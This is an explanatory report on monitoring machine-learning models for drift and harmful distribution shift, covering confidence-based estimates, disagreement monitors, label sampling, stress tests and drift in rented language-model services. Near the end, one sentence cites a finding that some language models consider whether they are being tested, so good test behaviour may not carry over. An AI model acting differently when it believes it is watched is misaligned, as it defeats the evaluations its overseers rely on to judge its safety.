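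Garg and colleagues therefore propose a method that does not need calibrated probabilities, called average thresholded confidence:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled validation cases. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. Suppose it is 0.62.
3. Estimate accuracy on new data as the share of cases above 0.62. If 80% of them exceed it, the estimate is 80%.

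The estimate can be accurate even if every confidence score is too high, because it assumes only that the share of new cases below the threshold still equals the error rate.

The table shows how far three methods' estimates were from the true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. The disagreement method trains two networks on the same data with different random starts and estimates the error rate as the share of cases on which their predictions differ. The thresholded method in this table uses a confidence score based on all the class probabilities instead of only the highest.

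| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite photographs | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate method in every row, but its error nearly tripled when the classes contained subgroups absent from the network's training data, as when a network trained on some dog breeds is tested on others. Operators should expect this to happen in practice, and an error of 11 points is larger than most tolerances for harmful drift. Thresholded confidence also fails in the living-costs example, because the share of applicants above the threshold does not change.

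Two papers from 2026 try to improve the confidence scores. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates each class separately, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Suppose a model predicts "healthy" for 90% of cases, with an average confidence of 92% and an accuracy of 90%, and "ill" for the other 10%, with an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 78%. Overall confidence and accuracy are both 88.8%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. If the share of "ill" predictions later rises to half, average confidence drops to 76%, while accuracy is 84%. Calibrating each class separately prevents this error. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, the researchers report that their full method, which also combines several confidence scores, reduced estimation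 error by 43% in real-world classification tasks.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, blend the deployed model's predictions with those of a second, general-purpose model, then measure how closely the deployed model agrees with the blend. This can reveal mistakes that the second model does not share. But if the correct answers have changed since both models were trained, both may make the same mistakes.

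There is little evidence on how these estimates perform as real data change over time. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues mainly studied differences in how images were acquired. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) comes closer to testing this. In its tests, average confidence became less reliable as the distribution of the detector's predictions moved away from that of the training labels. Another estimate, which compares the detector's outputs with the class frequencies in training, was less sensitive to this shift, and most of its errors stayed below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But comparing outputs with training frequencies could mislead an operator if the classes had since become more or less common.

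### Predicting which cases the model gets wrong

A model may be accurate overall but weak on a recognizable group, such as applicants with short credit histories. A second model can learn to recognize such cases, and a monitor can then track how common they are. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, build a detector this way:

1. Train an error predictor on labelled cases to estimate, from the input alone, how large the deployed model's error will be.
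2. On other labelled cases, choose a cutoff for the predicted error and one for the true error, so that at most 20% of the cases above the first are false flags, meaning that their true error is below the second. Among the pairs of cutoffs that qualify, take the one that catches the largest share of high-error cases.
3. In use, track the share of cases that the predictor flags. Subtract the share of false flags found in step 2 and a margin for sampling error. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds the original share of correct flags by more than a tolerance and a second margin.

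The margins hold at every step simultaneously, as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method for labelled data. Suppose the predictor originally flagged 12% of all cases, 10% correctly and 2% falsely. If it later flags 20%, the monitor calculates that at least 18% of all cases are high-error, before allowing for the margins. That is right only if false flags still make up no more than 2% of all cases. If they have grown to 8%, the true figure is 12% and the monitor's estimate is too high.

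The guarantee against false alarms depends on this assumption, which held in only about half of Amoukou and colleagues' tests. In the other half, false flags usually rose by less than one percentage point, which would matter little unless the tolerance was very small.

The error predictor only has to rank most cases correctly, so its estimates can be inaccurate. In one test, researchers took a classifier of celebrity photographs that performed poorly on men with blond hair and made such photographs much more common partway through the stream. The predictor explained only 35% of the variation in the classifier's errors, but the monitor's lower bound stayed close to one calculated from the true errors.

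A larger test used US census data. For each state, the researchers trained a classifier on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to data from the other states and Puerto Rico for 2014 to 2018. The detector caught 48% of the shifts that raised the error rate, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Putting the predicted errors straight into Podkopaev and Ramdas's method caught 1% of those shifts. Any rise in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial. The test is weak evidence about gradual drift, because nearly all the difference between Ohio in 2014 and Texas in 2018, for example, could be due to geography.

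The predictor is trained on past mistakes and uses only inputs. In the living-costs example, it would flag the same applicants as before, so the monitor would raise no alert while accuracy fell by 12 points.

### Disagreement between models that fit the old data

Two rules can fit the same past cases and still differ on new ones. Suppose nearly all of a lender's past applicants with high incomes also had long credit histories. A rule based on income and a rule based on credit history would make almost the same predictions. If many young people with high incomes but short credit histories start to apply, the two rules will disagree, and the lender cannot tell from the old data which is right. Disagreement between models is therefore a sign that the deployed model is receiving cases unlike those in its training data.

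Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this idea into a monitor called D3M:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over its raw scores instead of single values. Analysts can then sample many alternative sets of predictions.
2. Draw a batch of held-out cases from the original data and sample 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for it. Record the highest share of cases on which any set differs from the network's ordinary predictions. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
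3. Calculate the same maximum for each new batch. Raise an alarm if it is higher than in 90% of the original batches.

D3M was tested on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. In the first, a model trained on heart patients from Cleveland and Hungary was applied to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The second moved from CIFAR-10 photographs to a newer set collected in nearly the same way, and the third moved between hospitals that prepare and scan tissue slides differently. The table gives the share of 50-case batches in which each method detected the shift.

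| Method | Heart patients | New photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, which trains new models to disagree | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Uncertainty of an ensemble of networks | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Classifier that separates old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Test on the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
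| H-divergence | 37% | 4% | 23% |

Disagreement methods showed their clearest advantage on the new photographs. These look so much like the old ones that most comparisons of the two sets did no better than chance, but models that made the same predictions on the old photographs often made different ones on the new. D3M was usually somewhat less sensitive than Detectron, but it does not need the training data or any retraining once it is in use. With batches of 200, it detected each of the three shifts 99% to 100% of the time. Its results for small batches varied widely between runs. The 69% for heart patients has a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

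These rates are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly for how well D3M detected the harmful shifts, and a hospital would not have examples of future drift to tune on. The researchers also counted only runs in which D3M raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of unchanged batches.

The first three tests contain no harmless shifts, so they cannot show whether D3M ignores them. To test this, the researchers used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals and a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on older records and applied it to successive half-years from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly changed, and they report that D3M kept its false-alarm rate low at a test level of 5%, though they plot the rates without stating them. This is the most relevant test of D3M on real change over time, but it covers only harmless change.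 The researchers created a harmful change artificially in the same records by training a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and adding growing numbers of patients over 85, whose death rate was nearly ten times as high. All the methods detected this change.

Disagreement between models can also produce false alarms. Amoukou and colleagues describe a model that classifies every new case correctly, even though the new inputs lie in a region with no old data. Another model could match it on the old data but disagree with it in the new region, which would trigger a false alarm. When they tested Detectron on health-survey data, it raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 batches of 100 cases that contained no shift. In batches of 2,000 or more, it caught at least 96% of harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their own detector caught 40% to 74% of harmful shifts, and 2% to 4% of its alarms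 were false. A working test should not raise alarms on two-thirds of unchanged batches, so the setup may have suited Detectron badly. The comparison also comes from the team that developed the rival method.

Models can also agree and be wrong. On the Amazon reviews, the disagreement rate between two networks differed from the true error rate by 17.9 points, possibly because both made the same mistakes. D3M's theoretical guarantees assume no concept drift. For example, if living costs rise but applications stay the same, models fitted to the old data will agree with each other as much as before, even if their predictions become less accurate.

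### Labelling a small sample

Because no label-free method can rule out concept drift, the practical compromise is to label a few new cases. These must come from the whole stream, not just from suspicious cases, such as those with low confidence or a high predicted error. Suspicious cases are not typical of the stream, although checking them finds the most mistakes per label.

Suppose a bank's model scores 1,000 payments and 100 of them look suspicious. The model is wrong on 40% of the suspicious payments and 5% of the others, so it makes 40 + 45 = 85 errors, a rate of 8.5%. If investigators check only the suspicious payments, they will find an error rate of 40%. If they assume the model was right about all the others, they will calculate an overall rate of 4%. Now suppose fraudsters find a method that the model confidently accepts, and errors among the other 900 payments rise to 20%. The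 true overall rate rises to 22%, but the investigators miss the increase because they still find 40% among the suspicious payments.

A simple random sample avoids this bias. With 150 labels, the standard error of the estimated error rate would be about 2.3 percentage points. The bank can do slightly better by sampling suspicious payments more heavily and correcting for it. At the original error rates, the estimate is most precise if the bank checks about 30 of the 100 suspicious payments and 120 of the other 900, chosen at random within each group. Investigators would find about 12 errors in the first group, each representing 3.33 payments, and 6 in the second, each representing 7.5. The estimated total would be 40 + 45 = 85 errors, which is correct, and the standard error of the estimated error rate would be 2.0 percentage points.

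The bank therefore still uses most of its labels on payments that look ordinary. These are the labels that would also expose the new kind of fraud, because the expected number of errors among the 120 would rise from 6 to 24. The bank can check additional suspicious payments to correct them, but it should leave those results out of the estimate unless it weights them properly.

A random sample also removes the need to assume a particular type of drift. Zhang and colleagues combine such a sample with machine-made labels, and they point out that the assumptions behind purely label-free monitoring are hard to validate.

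Sampling works only where someone can determine the correct answer early. A pathologist can re-examine a tissue slide today, and an investigator can call a customer about a payment, but a lender must wait to see whether a new loan is repaid. To get unbiased labels, the lender would also have to approve a random few of the applicants it normally rejects, and accept the losses.

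## Stress testing models and their monitors

Monitoring reveals a problem only after it has begun, even with a well-chosen sample of labels. Developers can find a problem earlier with a stress test, in which they alter the conditions themselves. Ordinary validation can't do this because its cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Stress testing also differs from an adversarial attack, in which someone searches for inputs that make one particular model fail, however unlikely those inputs are to occur by chance. A stress tester chooses plausible conditions in advance and can apply the same test to several models.

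Stress tests have a longer history in banking. In 2009, for example, US regulators estimated how much the country's 19 largest bank holding companies would lose in a deeper recession and whether their capital would cover the losses.

### Three designs

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to stress test a model. The simplest is to split the test data into subgroups and score the model on each. For the lender, this would expose the model's weakness on applicants with short credit histories, which overall accuracy hides. The scores are less precise for small subgroups. When D'Amour and colleagues scored a classifier of skin conditions by skin type, they had only 109 cases of one type, so an accuracy of 70% on that type would have a standard error of 4 percentage points.

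Another kind of stress test measures how well the model performs on shifted data. Testers can collect new cases, for example with a different camera, or alter existing ones, for example by adding noise. Altering cases takes less work because they keep their old labels, but the alterations may not resemble any change that the model meets in use.

The third design compares the model's outputs on paired cases that differ in one respect. The lender could take 1,000 old applications and change only the recorded channel, from branch to phone app. Suppose 40 decisions switch from approval to rejection and 40 switch the other way. Overall accuracy might not change, but 8% of decisions depend on a detail that should not matter. The test also needs no labels, because the tester only has to know that the two answers should be the same.

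### Models with equal test scores

D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests to study underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on ordinary test data. The lender's two rules, one based on income and the other on credit history, were an example.

They also give an example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. If β is 0.2 and D is 10, the rate is 10% a day. If β is 0.6 and D is 2, the rate is also 10%, so early case counts can't distinguish the two. But in the standard model of an epidemic, the largest share of the population infected at one time is:

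1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD

This gives 15% for the first pair of values and 1.5% for the second. Choosing between the pairs by how well they fit the early data would be arbitrary.

Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. On ordinary test photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of which classifiers would do best on the altered ones.

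Researchers trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the hospital records of about 700,000 patients. They then altered the records in ways that could easily occur in practice, shifting the recorded time of day and removing blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The timing of records and the choice of tests can depend on staffing and ward routines as well as on a patient's health. The versions had performed almost equally on the original data, but on the altered data they performed worse and differed more from one another. Two versions that differed only in their random start mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different times.

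A stress-test result applies to one trained model and may not hold for another trained by the same procedure. An operator who retrains a model in response to drift therefore has to repeat the stress tests, even if the new model scores as well as the old one on ordinary tests.

### Generating X-rays from another scanner

Hospitals often want to know how a model will perform on a scanner for which they have few labelled images. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, tested whether generated images can answer this better than simple alterations such as blur. Their main experiment used PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays, and classifiers that detect pneumonia:

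1. They trained nine classifiers on images from Philips scanners and nine on images from another make, IDC. Each set of nine contained three network designs, each trained from three random starts.
2. They trained a generative model on images from both makes. It encodes an X-ray, replaces the scanner type and decodes the result into a new image, which should show the same patient's anatomy as the other scanner would have recorded it.
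3. They scored each classifier on generated images from the make it had not seen.
4. They scored it on real images from that make, selected to have the same mix of ages and pneumonia cases as the original test set.
5. For comparison, they altered the original test images in five simple ways: gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur.

Models were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks images with pneumonia above the others. Classifiers trained on IDC images did worse on real Philips images, while those trained on Philips images did better on real IDC images. Tests on generated images correctly predicted the direction of both changes, but the simple alterations did not predict the improvement. For the move to Philips, the change in score on generated images differed from the real change by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.041 to 0.045 for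 the simple alterations. For the move to IDC, generated images were no more accurate than blur, with average errors of 0.032 and 0.031 respectively.

The researchers repeated the experiment with the patient's recorded sex, with both changes at once, and with mammograms from three other scanners. The table shows how closely the predicted changes in score matched the real ones.

| Change | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple alteration | Direction predicted correctly by generated images |
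|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | Lower | 96% |

The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks because it pools one scanner change that raised scores with another that lowered them. Kendall's tau, a stricter measure, was 0.49. It is the share of classifier pairs that the test ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A test that predicted the direction of every change correctly but ranked the nine classifiers within each direction at random would average 0.53. The experiment is therefore good evidence that generated images can be used to predict whether a new scanner will raise or lower scores, but not which classifier will perform best with it.

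The generative model also needed images from the target scanners for training, though those images did not need diagnoses. A hospital therefore could not use this method to prepare for a scanner that has not yet produced any images.

### Repeated tries and close variants

Language models can answer the same question differently on different tries, so a test that asks each question once can overstate their reliability. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that are not steaming. They put each question to 18 models six times. The strictest score is the probability that a model answers a whole family correctly 16 times, with four tries at each question. If it got c of the six tries right, the chance that four tries drawn from those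 six are all right is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from c. The result is 100% for six right answers, 33% for five and 7% for four. The family's score is the product of the results for its four questions, so one mistake in 24 tries lowers it from 100% to 33%.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% on the strict score. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the strict score would be 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. The actual score was higher because errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Small gaps between models on single tries also became large on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points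 on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strict score.

A model that answered one question correctly could still fail its variants. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any error had an error on only one of their four questions. Testing only one version of each question would have missed many of these weaknesses.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Individuals working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores, but Kelly and colleagues did not measure whether people keep answering correctly when questions are repeated or varied. Operators can also rerun a fixed set of questions every day to detect changes in a language-model service.

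### Injecting a known change to test the monitor

A monitor also needs testing before anyone relies on it. Real data are poorly suited to this because, as *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) points out, nobody knows exactly when real drift occurred. An operator can instead insert a change into recorded data:

1. Run the monitor on the unaltered record and count the alarms. These are false alarms, unless the record contains real drift.
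2. Pick a random starting point and alter the later cases in a known way.
3. Run the monitor again. Record the delay before the first alarm after the change, and count the change as missed if no alarm comes before a deadline.
4. Repeat with other starting points, and with other kinds and sizes of change.

How the data is altered determines the kind of drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* includes three alterations that match the definitions used here. Randomly dropping cases of one class produces label shift, dropping every case in which one input is above its median produces covariate shift, and relabelling one class as another produces concept drift. The paper makes a change gradual by altering a growing share of cases, so that halfway through the transition each case has a 50% chance of being altered. An operator can also inject a software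 fault, such as the streaming service's failed table join.

The benchmark's researchers shuffled the records first, which also removes daily and seasonal patterns that can cause false alarms. An operator counting false alarms should therefore keep the records in their original order. The trial should also use the deployed model, because Iovine and colleagues found that the same detector can perform very differently on another model's errors.

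Stress tests should include weak drift as well as strong drift. Pullu and colleagues injected four types of concept drift into Trendyol's data by changing the labels but not the inputs. They made a strong and a weak version of each type, and used the weak versions to find where monitors fail. Approximate MMD caught most of the strong drift but missed all of the weak drift, so a test with only strong drift would have made it look much more reliable than it was.

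### Setting the threshold and the interval

Suppose a bank checks a random 50 payments a day and finds that its fraud model is wrong on 10% of them. It wants an alarm if the error rate rises to 15% or 20%. To simulate these rises, it takes a year of checked payments and reverses the labels of 5.6% or 11.1% of those that the model got right. It then compares three rules and counts a change as missed if no alarm comes within 14 days. If errors are independent, the trials should give roughly these results:

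| Rule | False alarms per year | Average delay, rise to 15% | Missed, rise to 15% | Average delay, rise to 20% | Missed, rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, alarm at 10 errors in 50 | 8.9 | 4.8 days | 4% | 1.8 days | 0% |
| Daily, alarm at 12 errors in 50 | 1.2 | 15.9 days | 40% | 3.5 days | 1% |
| Weekly, alarm at 47 errors in 350 | 1.2 | 9.0 days | 11% | 5.9 days | 0% |

If the bank can accept only one or two false alarms a year, the best interval between checks depends on the size of the rise. Daily checks find a rise to 20% sooner, because a single day's errors are often enough to trigger the alarm, but weekly checks find a rise to 15% sooner, because it shows up clearly only in a larger sample. A bank that considers a rise of 5 points harmful should therefore check weekly, with an alarm at 47 errors. A CUSUM updated every day would avoid part of this trade-off.

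The lower daily threshold detects both rises sooner than the weekly rule but causes 7.7 more false alarms a year. If a rise to 15% happens once a year, the lower threshold prevents 4.2 days of undetected errors. That is worthwhile only if preventing a day of such errors is worth more than avoiding about 1.8 false-alarm investigations.

False alarms can do further damage if each one triggers automatic retraining. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) tested three detectors at six thresholds on artificial streams with abrupt concept drift and found that frequent false alarms made the model less accurate in nearly all cases.

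A single recorded year gives the bank only a rough estimate of a rule's false alarm rate. A rule that averages three false alarms a year has a 20% chance of producing at most one in any given year. If the unaltered record produces many more alarms than expected from the table, the errors may come in clusters, or the record may contain real drift. The bank would have to examine the payments behind each alarm to find out which. The delays in the table also depend on prompt labels. If investigators need ten days to settle a case, the weekly rule takes an average of 19 days to detect a rise to 15%, and no rule can reliably meet a 14-day deadline.

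### Whether a pass predicts safe use

Passing stress tests establishes a model's safety in use only if the scenarios cover what will happen, the synthetic changes resemble real ones, and the model behaves the same way in use as in tests.

No list of stress-test scenarios can be complete. D'Amour and colleagues ran 100 versions of a language model through a dozen stress tests, and a version's result on one test was usually a poor predictor of its result on another. How well a version handled spelling errors, for instance, was only weakly related to how well it handled added negations. In their mathematical analysis of a simplified neural network, for every trained version, some small shift in the inputs roughly tripled its error but barely affected other versions trained the same way. Some changes also come from the operator rather than the data source. Vanderbilt, for example, extended its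 suicide-risk model to a broader group of patients, and a test on altered records of the original patients would not have revealed the effect.

Synthetic changes can be milder than real ones. In Stammel and colleagues' mammography tests, performance hardly changed on images with simple alterations but dropped substantially on real images from other scanners. Tests on generated images came closer to the real loss overall but still underestimated it, especially for one scanner. Strong alterations can also be too harsh and may degrade an image in ways that no scanner would. Comparing synthetic results with results from even a small set of real shifted cases can reveal either error, but hospitals often run stress tests because they lack such cases.

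An ordinary classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so its behavior in tests carries over if the operator deploys the same version with the same settings and data processing. Operators sometimes change these. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, reducing GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort lowered its strict score from 92% to 74%, so a company that tested the model at high effort but deployed it at low effort to save money would get a much less reliable system. Some language models also consider whether they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so their good behavior in a test may not carry over to real use.

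A failed stress test is easier to interpret than a pass. If the scenario is realistic, a failure identifies a specific weakness that developers can fix or users can avoid, while a pass applies only to the conditions tested. Operators can monitor whether the model is still running under those conditions. For example, a hospital that has tested its model on three types of scanner can record the scanner type with every image and set the monitor to raise an alarm as soon as a fourth appears.

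## Drift in language-model services

A company that rents a language model often can't tell which model produced an answer. Its software sends text to an endpoint, an address where a provider offers a particular model, and receives text back. The provider can change the model, or the software that runs it, without telling anyone. Customers who notice the answers getting worse call this drift, although a change by the provider may not be the cause.

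### Four changes that can look the same

Suppose a retailer's assistant answers questions about orders and returns. It uses a rented language model, the retailer's policy documents and an order database. A second language model, called a judge, scores a sample of the assistant's answers. A fall in the scores has at least four possible causes.

| What changed | Example | Is it drift in the strict sense? |
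|---|---|---|
| What people ask | Customers start to ask about a new product line | Yes, usually covariate shift |
| The model or its serving software | The provider updates the model or misconfigures a server | No, because the model changed and the data did not |
| Documents and tools | The retailer cuts its return period from 60 days to 30 | Yes if the correct answer changed, no if a tool broke |
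| The judge | The provider of the judge updates it | No, because only the measurement changed |

A shorter return period is concept drift because the same question now has a different correct answer. An assistant that reads an old copy of the policy will answer incorrectly. If someone renames a field in the order database, the assistant may receive nothing when it looks up an order, which is a software fault. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists failed interfaces and altered data formats among the ways that tools break, and warns that engineers often blame the model for these failures. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

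### Variation between repeated answers

The variation between repeated tries, described earlier, can also look like drift. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and picks each token at random from a probability distribution. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. If z_i is the model's score for token i, then:

P(i) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

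As the temperature T approaches zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, but repeated answers can differ even at zero. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different chips. A tiny numerical difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

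*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, January 2026) measured this variation by sending each prompt to two small models 20 or 30 times. The table gives the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs.

| Condition | gpt-4o-mini | llama3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, temperature 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Reworded prompt, temperature 0 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
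| Same prompt, temperature 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In 30 runs, 0.24 means about seven distinct answers. It doesn't measure how often runs differ, so it doesn't support Nicholson's interpretation of a different answer about a quarter of the time. If 24 runs gave one answer and the other six each gave a different one, two runs picked at random would differ 37% of the time. If the seven answers were about equally common, they would differ 89% of the time.

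The study compares only wording, so a paraphrase counts as a new answer. It has one author and covers two models, one of which is called Llama 3.1 in some places and Llama 3 in others. The figures may not carry over to other systems, but a monitor that raised an alarm whenever an answer differed from a stored one would still do so constantly. To detect drift, an operator first needs to run the same prompts many times over a short period, and then look for changes larger than the variation in those runs.

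### Summarizing what people ask

An operator can detect a change in what people ask by converting each prompt into an embedding and applying the two-sample tests described earlier. An alarm from such a test is hard to interpret because the numbers in an embedding have no plain meaning. Privacy rules may also forbid staff to read the prompts that triggered it. Structured summaries avoid both problems by sorting each request into named categories.

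Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe a system of this kind called ProxyDrift. Microsoft uses it in a suite of office software with hundreds of millions of users. It works in four steps:

1. Inside the protected production system, a language model labels each request in 17 categories, such as the user's intent, the tone and the expected length of the output. Software adds four more that need no judgement, such as the language of the request.
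2. Only these labels leave the protected system. Every day, software counts how common each one is.
3. For each category, ProxyDrift computes the distance d between the shares in production and the shares in a set of test prompts. It then shuffles the test set's shares among the labels many times and computes the average distance. The alignment score is 1 − d / (average shuffled distance), or zero if that is negative.
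4. It averages the scores, with less weight for categories that largely repeat others.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance. With P for the production shares, O for the test set's shares and M for the average of the two:

d = √( [KL(P‖M) + KL(O‖M)] / (2 ln 2) )

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose 60% of production requests ask for a new document, 30% for an edit and 10% for a summary, while the test set has 50%, 30% and 20%. The distance is then 0.125. The average distance over all six ways of assigning the test set's shares to the three kinds of request is 0.296, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.125/0.296 = 0.58.

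The researchers compared two test sets with one week of real requests for Excel documents, from 2 to 8 April 2026. A set that staff had assembled by hand over the years scored 0.284, while a synthetic set that ProxyDrift generated from the frequencies of labels and label pairs scored 0.917. The hand-made set also overstated the assistant's accuracy, which a judge model rated at an average of 4.29 out of 5 on that set and 3.71 on the synthetic one.

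The ProxyDrift evaluation is good evidence that an old test set can differ from real use, but it does not test whether ProxyDrift detects drift over time, because it compares test sets with a single week and never compares one week with another. It reports no drift event, false-alarm rate or detection delay. The synthetic set scored high partly because the system generated it from the same week's frequencies. A language model assigns most of the labels, so an update to that model could change the frequencies even if people asked the same things.

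ProxyDrift may be more useful for finding the cause of a problem. Levit and colleagues found somewhat more negative ratings for questions about Excel files when the answer depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling. Engineers then discovered that the software had been dropping some of this information to save space before passing the file to the model. After they restored it, between one and three of five sampled failures in each group became satisfactory. The samples are small, and none of the four differences in ratings was significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. In a separate analysis of document requests, the paper gives the share of positive ratings as 70.5% in one place and 27% in another, so its links between request types and satisfaction need checking.

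### Rerunning fixed prompts and scoring the answers

If an operator sends the same prompts every day, a change in the answers can't come from a change in what people ask. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) tested this approach at Yellow.ai, a company that sells customer-service agents. Each test replays a scripted conversation and replaces real tools with fixed replies, so changes in the tools can't affect the answers either. A judge model then checks whether the agent followed its instructions, such as authenticating the customer before taking any other step. The company ran the tests daily for three weeks on 35 agents.

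Seven of the 735 daily runs contained a failure. The researchers attribute these failures to drift in the underlying model, and their software rewrote the agents' instructions until every test passed. But they did not report how often tests fail when repeated on the same day. With an average of 52 tests per agent, the 735 runs contained about 38,000 tests. If each test had a 1 in 5,500 chance of failing through ordinary variation, about seven runs would have failed without any change in the model, and rewriting the instructions might have fixed nothing.

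Repeating the failed test would help to show whether the agent has drifted or the test failed by chance. Suppose the test failed once in 20 repeats when the agent was new and fails 8 times in 20 now. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. The analyst should leave the original failure out of the count, because it was the reason for choosing that test.

Someone also has to decide whether each answer is good. Operators often leave most of this to a judge model, whose own behavior can change. Suppose 90% of an assistant's answers are good, and the judge passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The reported pass rate is:

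0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 20% = 87.5%

If an update makes the judge stricter, so that it passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, the reported rate drops to 82% even though the assistant has not changed.

To detect judge drift, the operator can keep a fixed set of old answers and have the judge rescore them regularly. The answers stay the same, so if their scores change by more than the judge's ordinary variation, the judge has changed. This check can miss a judge that scores old answers well but misjudges new kinds of answers, so people should also score a small random sample of current answers. The operator can combine these human scores with the judge's scores using the prediction-powered method described earlier.

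PRISM used GPT-4.1 both to simulate the agent and to judge it, so an unannounced update to the model could change both at once. If the update made the judge more lenient, its scores might not show a decline in the agent's performance. Chaitanya and Gundakaram acknowledge that their results depend on how good the judge is.

### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

A large change in score can be misleading even when the prompts are fixed and each question has an objectively correct answer. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. They asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which many readers took as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

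Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in a reply that all 500 numbers were prime. When they also tested composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". On a test made up only of primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, even though neither can tell the two apart and both would score 50% on a balanced test. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behavior had changed, but that the test did not show a loss of ability.

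They made a similar objection to the paper's programming test. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly had fallen from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around its code. The test did not measure whether the code itself was correct.

Chen and colleagues later repeated the prime-number test with equal numbers of primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy was 84% in March and 51% in June. The March version did better than guessing, which weakens the claim that neither version could do the task. But the researchers attributed part of the decline to the June version being less willing to work through the steps when asked, which is also a change in behavior.

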